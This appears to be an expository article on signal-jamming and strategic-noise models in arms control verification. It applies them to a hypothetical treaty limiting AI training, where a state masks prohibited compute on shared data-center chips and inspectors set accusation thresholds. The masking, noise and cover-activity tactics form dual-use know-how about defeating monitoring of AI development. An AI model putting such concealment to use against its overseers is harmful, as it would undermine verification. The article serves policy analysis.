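# Signal-jamming and strategic noise models in arms control monitoring

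## What it means to corrupt an inspector's evidence

In arms control monitoring, inspectors check whether a state is complying with a treaty, usually using evidence that the state can influence. Signal-jamming models describe a party that secretly manipulates such evidence to lead an observer to the wrong conclusion. Economists developed these models to study competition between firms, but the models also fit treaty inspection well, including inspection under a possible treaty on artificial intelligence (AI).

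Suppose a state has agreed to limit the training of new AI models. The inspector, which may be another state or an international body, can see how much computing the state's data centers use in total but not what each chip is doing, and most of the chips are serving paying customers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, divides a developer's computing among customer services, research on stronger models and safety research, which all use the same chips. A central task for any such treaty is therefore to identify the forbidden use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets a policy goal of verifying that known computing is not going into a large training run.

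Suppose the data centers use 100 units of computing in a month, and the inspector calculates that the declared customer work should have needed 95. The reading is the difference, the 5 units that declared work does not explain. The customers' jobs may have run inefficiently, the inspector's estimate may have been a little off, or the state may have run training that the treaty forbids. The inspector has to judge from this reading, so a state that wants to cheat has good reason to make it smaller or harder to interpret.

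### The shopkeeper's version

The term "signal-jamming" comes from *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986). In its model, a new entrant to a market does not know how profitable it will be, so it uses its current profit to decide whether to stay. The established firm cuts its price, which lowers the entrant's profit. The entrant then becomes more pessimistic about its prospects and may leave.

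*Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, gives a similar example with numbers. An entrant is considering building a $30,000 plant. It expects an operating profit of $50,000 if demand is strong, which has a probability of 0.3, and $10,000 if demand is weak. Its expected operating profit is 0.3 × $50,000 + 0.7 × $10,000 = $22,000, which does not cover the plant. But the entrant can first test its product in one area for $5,000. If the trial reveals demand, the entrant builds only when demand is strong and earns $20,000 after paying for the plant. That option is worth 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000, slightly more than the trial costs. If the established firm secretly offers discounts in the trial area, however, the entrant's sales disappoint even when demand is strong, and it stays out of a market where it would have made money.

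Economists use the term "signal jamming" inconsistently. Bolton and colleagues call a secret price cut "test market predation" and reserve "signal jamming" for an open one. Other economists use the term for hidden acts. In *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, an experimental study, the entrant sees only the resulting profits, never the established firm's action. The hidden sense is more useful for inspection, so here signal jamming means a hidden, costly action that changes the evidence an observer uses to infer something.

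Open interference can also do damage, as an example from Bolton and colleagues shows. In 1971 Procter & Gamble began testing its Folger coffee in a few cities in the eastern United States. General Foods, whose Maxwell House brand held 43 percent of the eastern market, cut prices in those cities below its average variable cost, at times below the cost of the raw beans. Procter & Gamble could see the price war but not how Folger would sell without one, and it took eight years to complete its expansion in the East. (The Federal Trade Commission ruled the pricing lawful in 1984 because it found that General Foods lacked market power.) Similarly, an inspector who detects interference knows that the reading is spoiled but does not recover the lost information.

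### Signalling, lying and radio jamming

Unlike signal-jamming, signalling means doing something costly to convince others of a fact about oneself. A firm with low costs might charge a price that a high-cost rival could not sustain, and a bluffer might imitate it. In Fudenberg and Tirole's signal-jamming model, everybody already knows the established firm's characteristics, so its price cut does not reveal them. The cut influences the entrant's beliefs about the entrant's own future.

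Treaty violation falls somewhere between the two, because a violator knows that it is cheating. In the original signal-jamming models, the established firm knows no more about the size of the market than the entrant does. *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (Rasmusen 1997) gives the established firm that knowledge, so its model fits a treaty more closely. That knowledge also lets a firm in a small market prove that it is not jamming, by pushing its revenue down to a level that no firm in a large market would accept. The treaty counterpart would be a compliant state that invites inspections so intrusive that they would expose a violator.

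Lying in a declaration takes fewer resources than signal jamming and is easier to test. If a state overstates its customer work, the inspector can check that claim against measurements. The distinction is less clear in the example above, where the inspector subtracts declared work from total use. If the inspector takes the declaration on trust, a false figure lowers the reading by itself. Signal jamming in the strict sense starts when the state uses resources to make the measurements match its claim.

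Successful signal jamming leaves the inspector with a reading that looks ordinary. It differs in this way from radio jamming, which floods a channel with interference that the listener usually notices. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, a polemic from a conservative American think tank, accused Moscow of jamming monitoring satellites and encrypting the data its missiles sent back during tests. Whether or not the accusation was fair, the United States knew it was missing something, and it could complain because the agreements prohibited interference with the other side's means of verification.

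### Three ways to spoil a reading

Masking is signal jamming that lowers the average reading. A violator might, for instance, drop some of its declared customer work so that total computing stays near the level the inspector expects. This concealment costs it the revenue from those customers.

Strategic noise is randomness that a party deliberately adds to the evidence without changing its average. If a state's unexplained computing swings widely from month to month for no commercial reason, 5 units in one particular month no longer looks unusual. The closest published security model is in *Deterrence games and the disruption of information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023). In the model, one country must use imperfect intelligence to decide whether to strike a potential bomb builder, and some builders can make that intelligence no better than a coin toss. If the intelligence is normally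 right 90 percent of the time, a builder who disrupts it lowers the chance of triggering a warning from 90 percent to 50 percent. The ability to disrupt helps the builder who has it, but as disruption becomes more likely, the other side becomes more aggressive, and everyone can end up worse off, including builders. This kind of disruption is not quite strategic noise as defined above, because it also lowers the average rate of warnings about real builders. Most real interference would probably also combine added randomness with a change in the average.

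Cover activity is lawful work whose size or variability makes prohibited work harder to pick out. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the two missiles were identical from the outside, so an inspector with only photographs could count them but not tell which kind they were. Prohibited training among commercial jobs on the same chips poses a similar problem, but the commercial jobs earn money, so a state may have a great deal of cover activity without having planned any. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists likely similarities between nuclear and AI verification, including items with both civilian and military uses and the need to restrict companies as well as governments.

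A violator will tend to choose whichever of these methods works best against the inspector it faces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that a whole inspection system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest check, because a rational violator will target that check. This rule of thumb omits two things that matter when concealment takes resources: some routes take more than others, and a violator can spread a violation thinly over several routes.

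### Beliefs, errors and equilibrium

An inspector's prior belief is the probability it assigns to a violation before it sees the reading, and its posterior belief is the probability it assigns afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by weighting each explanation by how probable it was beforehand and how often it would produce the observed reading.

That calculation requires a model of measurement error, usually the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which small errors are common, large ones are rare, and errors in either direction are equally likely. The standard deviation measures the spread of the readings. About 68 percent fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two.

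Suppose that in the data center example, a compliant state's readings average zero with a standard deviation of 2 units, and prohibited training would add 5 units on average. The inspector accuses the state whenever the reading is above 4. The false-alarm probability, which is the chance of accusing a compliant state, is then about 2.3 percent. The hit probability, which is the chance of accusing a violator, is about 69 percent.

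If the prior probability of a violation is 10 percent, then in 1,000 such cases the 100 violators produce about 69 accusations and the 900 compliant states produce about 21. About 77 percent of accusations are therefore correct. After a month without an accusation, the probability of a violation falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

Suppose next that violators mask 2 of their 5 units. The hit probability drops from 69 to 31 percent, while the false-alarm probability doesn't change, since compliant states have nothing to mask. Accusations are now right only about 60 percent of the time. After a quiet month, the chance of a violation is 7 percent, but an inspector who doesn't suspect masking would put it at 3 percent. Most of the harm comes from this underestimate, because each quiet month reassures the inspector more than it should.

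A competent inspector would soon become suspicious, so modelers look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Jamming can work in equilibrium even though the observer knows it may be happening and allows for it. If the established firm always makes strong demand look weak, the entrant knows that a poor trial is uninformative and relies on its prior. With Bolton and colleagues' figures, it then expects $22,000 against a cost of $30,000, so it stays out.

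The outcome changes if the entrant is more optimistic at the start. If the probability of weak demand is 0.4 instead of 0.7, entering without any information is worth $34,000. Constant jamming would then fail, because the entrant would ignore the trial and build. In Rasmusen's equilibrium for this case, the established firm jams only some of the time, which his formula puts at two times in three with these figures. After a poor trial, the entrant sees even odds of weak demand. Entry is then worth exactly what the plant costs, and the entrant enters only some of the time. This result holds only if keeping the market is valuable enough to justify jamming, but not so valuable that a firm in a small market would rather signal. Under a treaty, cheating and concealment may likewise each occur with some probability, even when every party calculates carefully.

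In the original signal-jamming models, the established firm does not know the size of the market, so it jams by the same amount in every case, and an entrant who works out the amount can add it back. The firm still has to jam, because an entrant who expects a price cut would read undistorted sales as a sign of unusually strong demand. Under a treaty only the violator masks, so an inspector that added 2 units back to every reading would also raise the readings of compliant parties. Its false-alarm probability would go from 2.3 to about 16 percent.

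Much also depends on commitment, the inspector's ability to bind itself in advance to a rule for inspecting or responding. Without it, an inspector that has promised to inspect thoroughly may stop inspecting once the promise has deterred cheating, and a state that foresees this will not be deterred.

### Published models and new derivations

Economists have published signal-jamming models since the 1980s. In Taub's *Signal-jamming in the Frequency Domain* (2023), two firms produce more than they otherwise would to blur what each can learn from the market price. Arms control researchers have also published models of imperfect detection. Donald Wittman used one to show that, paradoxically, a state will use verification technology less often when the technology is better.

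A short search found no paper that applies signal jamming by name to an AI treaty, though it could easily have missed one in such a young literature. The application to AI is therefore derived from the published models and is only as trustworthy as its assumptions.

Gan's agreement game comes closest, but neither country can choose to hide from the monitors, whose findings are always truthful. In the game, two countries pause development and pay for monitoring, which finds evidence of a secret advance at some average rate per month. In Gan's main example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up in secret. An average of 0.032 findings a month is enough to deter it, which amounts to a 32 percent chance of detecting the advance in time. Neither country would pay for more than 0.056 findings a month.

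In that example, a violator might also be able to conceal its program and halve the rate at which monitoring finds it, at no cost to itself. The countries would then have to buy monitoring that yields 0.064 findings a month against an open program to get 0.032 against a hidden one. That is more than either will pay for, so the agreement would fail on its first day.

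## Deciding when imperfect evidence justifies an accusation

Most evidence about treaty compliance is less certain than the findings in Gan's game, which are always true. The inspector has to decide how strong the evidence must be before accusing the state, and the state will try to guess that standard when deciding whether to cheat. The simplest model of these two decisions leaves out masking and strategic noise, so the state can influence the reading only by choosing whether to cheat.

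O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, built such a model in response to a 1981 promise by Eugene Rostow, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to seek treaty provisions that would make ambiguous situations less likely. O'Neill thought this was the wrong goal. Verification is supposed to deter violations and avoid false accusations, and a system that does both better can still leave the inspector less certain when something suspicious turns up. Such doubts also arose in practice. The Reagan administration later listed twelve actual or likely Soviet violations, and the Arms Control Association, which favored the treaties, answered each one. By O'Neill's count, six of those disputes were purely about the facts and only two purely about what the treaties meant.

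### The payoffs and the order of moves

O'Neill's game has one inspector and one inspected state. Each makes a yes-or-no choice, which gives four outcomes:

| | Inspector does not accuse | Inspector accuses |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | inspector gets *t*, state gets *b* | inspector gets *w*, state gets *c* |
| State cheats | inspector gets *z*, state gets *A* | inspector gets *y*, state gets *d* |

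The inspector most prefers an undisturbed treaty (*t*) and least prefers letting a violation pass (*z*). The state most prefers cheating without being accused (*A*) and least prefers *d*. The other values lie in between.

Both sides know all of these values except *A*, which measures how strongly the state wants to cheat. The state knows *A*, while the inspector knows only how probable each value of *A* is. *A* determines the state's choice, but the inspector can't see *A*, so to the inspector the choice looks random, with known odds.

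In O'Neill's model, the state learns its motive and then cheats or complies. Without seeing that choice, the inspector sets a threshold for evidence, looks at the reading, and accuses the state if the evidence meets the threshold. Because the state has already acted, the inspector has no reason to be tougher than the evidence warrants, and it cannot commit in advance to being tougher. Other game theorists had allowed their inspectors to make such commitments, but O'Neill argued that a sensible government would not make an accusation it expected to regret unless something forced it to.

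### The identification curve

In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which American intelligence agencies rated their ability to verify a treaty. A chance of 90 percent or more of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence." O'Neill pointed out that a single number cannot describe a verification system, because an inspector that accuses everybody also catches every violator. A proper description gives the hit probability and the false-alarm probability together, for every threshold the inspector might choose. O'Neill plots one against the other and calls the result the identification curve. (Engineers call it the receiver operating characteristic.)

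In the data center example, where prohibited training adds 5 units to the average reading, four points on the curve are:

| Accuse if the reading is above | False-alarm probability | Hit probability | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 0.6% | 50% | 23 |
| 4 units | 2.3% | 69% | 6.5 |
| 3 units | 6.7% | 84% | 1.9 |
| 2 units | 16% | 93% | 0.5 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a particular reading if the state is cheating, divided by its probability if the state is complying. It is also the slope of the curve at the point where that reading is the threshold for an accusation. The slope falls as the inspector accepts weaker evidence, so the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. One test is better than another if its curve lies above and to the left of the other's, since the inspector can get more hits with fewer false alarms.

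The curve describes only the measurement, so two inspectors with the same instruments but different fears will choose different points on it. Masking moves the curve itself. Seismologists can draw curves from records of past earthquakes and nuclear explosions, but O'Neill noted that nobody had tried to conceal those explosions, so a realistic curve would need a physical model of the evasion.

### Setting the threshold

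The inspector should accuse when doing so gives it a higher expected payoff than staying silent. With O'Neill's payoffs, that happens when

(odds of a violation before the reading) × (likelihood ratio) > (*t* − *w*) / (*y* − *z*).

The right-hand side is the inspector's loss from accusing a compliant state divided by its loss from letting a violation pass. If the two losses are equal, the inspector should accuse when it thinks guilt is more likely than not. If a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false accusation, it should accuse whenever the probability of guilt exceeds 1 in 11. In the data center example, with a 10 percent prior, the inspector would accuse at readings above about 4.3 units in the first case and 2.4 units in the second.

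That prior can't simply be assumed, though, because it depends on how the state expects the inspector to behave. A state cheats if its motive is above some cutoff *a\**, at which cheating and complying pay equally well:

*a\** × (1 − hit probability) + *d* × (hit probability) = *b* × (1 − false-alarm probability) + *c* × (false-alarm probability).

The more readily the inspector accuses, the stronger a motive the state needs to cheat. But an inspector that expects little cheating demands stronger evidence before accusing. O'Neill proves that exactly one equilibrium satisfies both conditions, so the model gives a definite prediction about the effect of a better test.

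At the threshold, the inspector is indifferent between accusing and staying silent. The prior odds of cheating times the likelihood ratio of that borderline reading must therefore equal the harm of a false accusation divided by the harm of a missed violation. Since those harms are fixed, the amount of cheating in equilibrium depends only on how incriminating the borderline reading is, and most of the paradoxes about better tests follow from this.

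### A better test that leaves more doubt

In O'Neill's first example, the inspector gets 0 if it accuses the state. If it makes no accusation, it gets 1 if the state complied and −1 if the state cheated. The state gets 0 if it complies and −1 if it cheats and is accused. If it cheats and is not accused, its gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The test has two possible readings, "guilty" and "innocent."

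| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a guilty reading if the state cheats | .30 | .76 |
| Chance of a guilty reading if it complies | .20 | .10 |
| Probability of cheating | .533 | .116 |
| Chance of an accusation after a guilty reading | 1 | .617 |
| Chance of an accusation after an innocent reading | .026 | 0 |
| Belief in guilt after a guilty reading | .632 | .500 |
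| Belief in guilt after an innocent reading | .500 | .034 |

The two beliefs after a guilty reading follow from Bayes' rule. With the original indicator, a violator produces a guilty reading in .30 × .533 = .160 of all cases, and a compliant state produces one in .20 × .467 = .093. The chance of guilt is then .160 / (.160 + .093) = .632. With the improved indicator, the corresponding products are .76 × .116 and .10 × .884, both about .088, so the chance of guilt is one half.

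The guilty reading is now much stronger evidence, since its likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to 7.6. But the state now cheats so rarely that a guilty reading is as likely to be a false alarm as to reflect a violation. An inspector that ignored deterrence and still assumed a 53 percent chance of cheating would put the chance of guilt at 90 percent.

The belief is exactly .500 because, with equal costs, that is this inspector's cutoff for accusing. Under the original indicator, cheating is so common that an innocent reading puts the belief at the cutoff, while under the improved indicator a guilty reading does. A guilty reading now leaves the inspector with a harder decision, because accusing and staying silent are equally good, whereas accusing was previously better by .263.

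It is still much better off overall. O'Neill's payoffs give it an average of 0 with the original indicator, no more than it would get by accusing every time, and .767 with the improved one. (O'Neill's table prints .727 and .891 instead. Those figures come out if a missed violation counts as +1 rather than −1, so they look like a sign error. The ranking of the two indicators does not change.)

### A better test that brings more cheating

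In O'Neill's second example, the inspector is more nervous, and the results imply that it accuses whenever the chance of guilt is above 1 in 11. The original indicator gives a guilty reading for 44 percent of violators and 20 percent of compliant states, and the improved one does so for 46 percent and 10 percent. Although the improved indicator is more accurate for both groups, the probability of cheating rises from .125 to .143.

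This inspector always accuses after a guilty reading and sometimes accuses after an innocent one, so an innocent reading must leave the inspector indifferent between accusing and not accusing. Under the original indicator, 56 percent of violators and 80 percent of compliant states produce an innocent reading, a likelihood ratio of .70. Under the improved indicator, 54 percent of violators and 90 percent of compliant states do, a ratio of .60. The inspector is indifferent when the odds of cheating times this ratio equal 1/10, which gives odds of 1 to 7 (a probability of .125) under the original indicator and 1 to 6 (.143) under the improved one. Because an innocent reading is now stronger evidence of compliance, the inspector accuses less often after seeing one, and the state cheats slightly more often. The overall false-alarm probability drops from .238 to .103, while the hit probability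 falls only from .467 to .462.

O'Neill calls a test "sluggish" if it works best for an inspector that is slow to accuse. A seismic network would become sluggish if a treaty allowed inspectors to drill for radioactivity after each suspicious event. Inspectors would almost never accuse falsely, but they would still miss the explosions that the network did not flag.

O'Neill adds that both sides prefer the improved indicator. This is true of the state, which faces fewer accusations either way, but it is less clear for the inspector. Since the inspector is willing to accuse after either reading, its average payoff is the same as if it accused every time. Extra cheating raises that payoff only if the inspector gains more from accusing a guilty state than an innocent one. If it gains the same from both, as in the first example, the better indicator does not change its average payoff.

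In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion. Some commentators doubted it was a test because the ocean there is so rough, though a tester might choose such a place for exactly that reason. O'Neill also shows, less paradoxically, that when cheating costs the state more, whether or not it is accused, the state cheats less and the inspector demands more evidence. This holds for every identification curve and set of payoffs the model allows, but it assumes that the state does not choose the added cost. A state that pays for masking chooses that cost and also changes the curve, so the result no longer applies directly.

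### Using a better test less often

The indicator in O'Neill's examples costs nothing to consult, so they cannot illustrate Wittman's paradox, in which a country with better technology uses it less often. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989), no third party enforces the treaty, so each country must find it worthwhile to keep the agreement going. The analysis covers both simultaneous and sequential moves.

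A small example, which is not Wittman's, shows one way this can happen. Suppose that each use of the technology has a cost, and that a state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 3 from a detected one. The state is indifferent between cheating and complying when its chance of getting caught is 1 in 4. If the technology detects half of violations when it is used, the inspector must use it half the time to reach that chance. If it detects 80 percent, the inspector needs to use it only about 31 percent of the time.

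Cheating also falls. If catching a violation is worth 20 times the cost of looking, the inspector is willing to look only when the chance of catching one is at least 1 in 20. The state therefore cheats 10 percent of the time when the inspector has the weaker technology and 6.25 percent of the time when the inspector has the stronger. A drop in inspections after an upgrade thus does not prove neglect, although the right inspection rate is harder to find when the state can also respond with concealment.

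### When there are several suspects

In a treaty with many parties, the inspector may also find signs of prohibited training on rented chips without knowing who rented them. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) studied this kind of problem in cyberwarfare in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. In their model, at most one of several suspects gets an opportunity to attack. The defender sees an imperfect signal of who attacked and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The defender corresponds to the inspector, and retaliation to an accusation.

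The defender can make three kinds of mistakes. In a false alarm, it perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the hackers had been hired by the Michigan Democratic Party to simulate an attack. In a missed detection, the defender fails to recognize a real attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon attributed a series of intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to originate, before it learned that the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

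If retaliation harms a suspect equally whether or not it is guilty, the suspect attacks when its gain is larger than the *increase* in the chance of retaliation that an attack brings. With a single suspect and a yes-or-no response, that increase is the hit probability minus the false-alarm probability. In O'Neill's first example, however, a false accusation does not harm the accused state, so false alarms do not directly weaken deterrence. Anyone adapting these models to a treaty has to choose between the two assumptions. The first seems more realistic for most treaties, because a state that expects an accusation whatever it does has little reason to comply.

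If one of several suspects starts attacking more often, the defender will blame it for a larger share of the attacks and the others for a smaller share. The others then face less retaliation when they attack, so they attack more too. Baliga and colleagues see this in the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed the attack through North Korean addresses, and North Korea was already a prime suspect for such attacks.

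The process does not escalate without limit, because how guilty each suspect looks depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If every suspect doubled its rate of attack, each would look at least as guilty as before and face at least as much retaliation. The model therefore has only one equilibrium. But a defender that watches only its most aggressive adversary makes it easier for all the others to attack without being blamed.

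A false flag, an attack disguised as somebody else's, is a form of signal jamming. Baliga and colleagues find that a suspect able to imitate others prefers to imitate aggressive suspects and those whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against such suspects is especially convincing.

### Which improvements help

In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also does so if the new detections never lead to retaliation against the wrong party or if the accuracy of identification stays the same. But the defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without being able to identify the culprit. The culprit escapes either way, but detecting the attack also makes the evidence against everyone else harder to interpret.

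Baliga and colleagues use an example to show how better detection can backfire. In it, Israel and Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who did it. Before detection improves, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest produce a signal that usually indicates an Israeli attack. A second signal can come only from a Saudi attack. Iran retaliates after either signal, which deters Israel from attacking in a fifth of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in half.

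Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they produce the "Saudi" signal. When Iran sees that signal, the probability that Saudi Arabia attacked is now only 38 percent, so Iran stops retaliating after it, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of those extra Saudi attacks produce the "Israeli" signal, so the probability that Israel attacked when Iran sees that signal falls from 76 to 62 percent. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

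More information can hurt the defender even when there is only one suspect. In another example, a signal appears after 75 percent of attacks and 25 percent of the time when there is no attack. The defender retaliates if guilt is more likely than not, and in equilibrium the suspect attacks a quarter of the time. Suppose the defender then discovers a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and can find it in a third of the attacks that it detects. Finding the snippet proves guilt, but a signal without it becomes weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3. The attack rate rises from 1/4 to 1/3, for the same reason that cheating rose in O'Neill's second example. The defender ends up worse off if an attack harms it more than half as much as a wrongful retaliation does.

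The harm occurs because the attacker knows about the improvement and the defender can't commit to ignoring it. A secret improvement could only help the defender. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) model an intermediate case, in which a country seeking a nuclear bomb does not know how precise its enemy's intelligence is.

Baliga and colleagues' finding that fewer false alarms always help seems to contradict O'Neill's second example, in which cheating increased even though false alarms halved and hits rose slightly. The results differ because Baliga and colleagues assume no retaliation after an innocent signal, while O'Neill's nervous inspector sometimes accuses after one. The finding that fewer false alarms always help is therefore safe to use only for an inspector that never accuses or retaliates after an innocent signal.

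If that condition holds, a model with a single inspected state can use the results on false alarms and better detection, as well as the warning about refining evidence that already triggers an accusation. The emboldening effect, the false flags and the Iranian example all require at least two suspects. A treaty with one inspected state may still involve multiple suspects if the inspector has to work out which of several companies ran the prohibited training.

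### What commitment is worth

Unlike O'Neill's model, Weissenberger's *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (1991) assumes that the inspector can commit in advance to a rule for making accusations. The treaty in this model limits the size of nuclear tests, and the inspector announces the measured yield above which it will challenge the other side. Its best choice is a threshold that only just deters cheating. Once the other side complies, every challenge is a false alarm, and a lower threshold would only add more.

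Applying this idea to O'Neill's first example (a calculation that neither author makes) shows how much an inspector can gain from commitment. With the improved indicator, the inspector would promise to accuse after 66 percent of guilty readings, compared with 62 percent without commitment. That raises the hit probability to one half, at which even the most strongly motivated state gains nothing by cheating. Cheating falls from 12 percent to zero, the false-alarm probability rises only from 6.2 to 6.6 percent, and the inspector's average payoff rises from .767 to .934. With the original indicator, the inspector would have to accuse 43 percent of compliant states to achieve the same deterrence, and the payoff would be .571, less than the .767 that the improved indicator yields without commitment.

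Weissenberger notes that an inspector whose promise to challenge violations has worked is then tempted to stop challenging anyone, which is the usual difficulty with commitment. At the best threshold for an accusation, even slightly underestimating the state's motive to violate makes deterrence fail and sharply lowers the inspector's payoff, so it makes sense to leave a margin. Weissenberger also considers an inspector that doesn't know whether the other side would always comply, always violate, or comply only under threat. If the third type is likely enough, the inspector should set its threshold to deter. Otherwise it should weigh the evidence against the odds of a violation.

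Commitment also removes the harm from extra information, because an inspector that can bind itself can promise to ignore anything it would be better off not knowing. The information may even help. In the code snippet example, a committed defender could deter every attack with or without the snippet, but using it would reduce the chance of retaliating wrongly from 1/6 to 1/12.

Baliga and colleagues find that with commitment, every suspect attacks less often, or at least no more often, and the defender retaliates at least as often after some signals, though not necessarily after all of them. In one example with a single suspect, a strong signal appears after half of all attacks and a sixth of the time when there is no attack, while a weak signal appears a third of the time in either case. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after both signals, and the suspect attacks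 at every opportunity. With commitment, the defender retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one, and the suspect passes up half its opportunities. Retaliating after the weak signal does not deter attacks, because attacking does not make that signal more likely.

When there are several suspects, the committed defender should increase its threats against those that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. These are the suspects whose attacks leave distinctive evidence, or whom a slightly larger threat would deter.

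An AI treaty could try to commit its parties to a response by settling it beforehand. Under an agreement on AI chips outlined in War on the Rocks, a jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and other monitoring, and the parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. Fixed consequences could also help discourage states from adding noise. The choice of penalties matters too, because Baliga and colleagues show that giving a defender a more damaging way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence in their model, while adding a milder option can weaken deterrence. A defender that is unsure who is guilty will be tempted to use the milder option, and potential attackers know this before they decide whether to attack.

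## Modelling a state that pushes the reading down

Unlike the state in O'Neill's game, a state that can mask has to decide how many resources to put into lowering the reading, and the inspector has to guess that amount before it can interpret the reading. Signal-jamming models solve these two problems together. In the simplest ones, the observer guesses correctly and fully corrects for the manipulation, but the manipulator still has to use the resources.

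### Manipulation that fools nobody

What the entrant in Fudenberg and Tirole's model tries to work out from its early profits, as Rasmusen explains, is its own fixed cost. In a stripped-down version, the entrant's profit is *r* − *d* − *F*, where *r* is its revenue under normal competition, *d* is the damage from a hidden price cut and *F* is the fixed cost. An entrant that expects damage of *d̂* calculates its fixed cost as

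*r* − *d̂* − profit = *F* + (*d* − *d̂*).

It therefore overestimates the cost by however much the damage exceeds its expectation.

Suppose the entrant's fixed cost, *F*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the entrant leaves if it thinks *F* is above 6. Its departure is worth 20 to the established firm, which can cut prices to reduce the entrant's profits by *d*, at a cost to itself of *d*²/2. Each extra unit of *d* raises the chance of departure by a tenth, which is worth 2, so the firm keeps cutting until the marginal cost, *d*, is also 2. An entrant that can do this calculation adds 2 back to its profits, works out *F* correctly and leaves 40 percent of the time. It would leave just as often if there were no price cut and it expected none, so the firm gains nothing from the 2 it spends. But if the firm stopped cutting prices, the entrant would still add back 2 and would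 leave only when *F* was above 8, which is 20 percent of the time, so the firm would save 2 but lose 4 from the lower chance of departure.

Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model, which first appeared in 1982, applies the same logic to a worker. Output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They pay for the ability they infer, so working harder now raises the worker's later wage. Employers subtract the effort they expect, so a worker who did less than that would look less able than he is. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, fixed several mathematical errors in the model and found that its results stay qualitatively the same.

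Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied the argument to the stock market. Investors forecast a firm's future from its current earnings, which have a lasting part and a temporary part. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, such as by skimping on client service. The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + *r* dollars next year, where *r* is the discount rate on the stock, and each further dollar costs more. A manager who cared only about long-run value would not borrow at all.

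Stein's managers also care about today's share price, because they will sell a fraction *w* of their shares. One more dollar of reported earnings raises investors' forecast for every future year by *α*, the weight they put on the latest figure, and so raises the share price by *α*/*r*. Managers borrow until the last dollar costs them, next year,

(1 + *r*)/(1 − *w*) × (1 + *wα*/*r*).

If *r* and *w* are both 10 percent, and permanent and temporary shocks to earnings have equal variance, then *α* is 0.62 and the last dollar costs $1.98. An efficient firm would not pay more than $1.10. If temporary shocks have ten times the variance of permanent ones, investors rely less on current earnings and the cost of the last dollar falls to $1.55.

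Investors in this model know how much managers borrow, so they subtract it and value the firm correctly. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't discount them, but managers would take advantage of investors who trusted them.

### The treaty version

A treaty model can use the same algebra with the sign reversed, since a violator wants to look worse at computing than it is. The derivation is new, although every step in it has a published precedent. The inspector sees

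*y* = *θ* − *a* + *ε*,

where *y* is the reading, *θ* is the amount of prohibited computing, *a* is the amount masked and *ε* is measurement error. Both *θ* and *ε* follow normal distributions, and the error averages zero. The inspector knows their variances, the variance being the square of the standard deviation. Masking costs the state *ca*²/2, so each additional unit is harder to hide than the last. The state then suffers a sanction of *s* for every unit of prohibited computing that the inspector estimates.

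The inspector starts from an average *μ* and expects masking of *â*. It adds *â* back to the reading, but it also knows that an unusually high or low reading is partly error, so it moves only part of the way from *μ* toward the corrected figure:

estimate of *θ* = *μ* + *λ*(*y* + *â* − *μ*), where *λ* = var(*θ*) / (var(*θ*) + var(*ε*)).

The weight *λ* is close to 1 if the instrument is precise and close to 0 if most of the variation in readings is error.

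The state takes this formula as given. One more unit of masking lowers the reading by 1, the estimate by *λ* and the sanction by *sλ*, while its marginal cost is *ca*. The state therefore masks until the two are equal, which gives

*a\** = *sλ*/*c*.

In equilibrium the inspector's expectation is correct, so *â* = *a\**. The corrected reading is then *θ* + *ε*, which is what the inspector would have seen if the state had not masked.

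Suppose that prohibited computing averages 10 units with a variance of 4, that *s* = 2 and *c* = 1, and that the inspector replaces its instrument with a better one:

| | Original instrument | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance | 4 | 1 |
| Weight on the reading (*λ*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Masking (*a\**) | 1 | 1.6 |
| Cost of masking to the state | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Variance of *θ* that remains after the reading | 2 | 0.8 |

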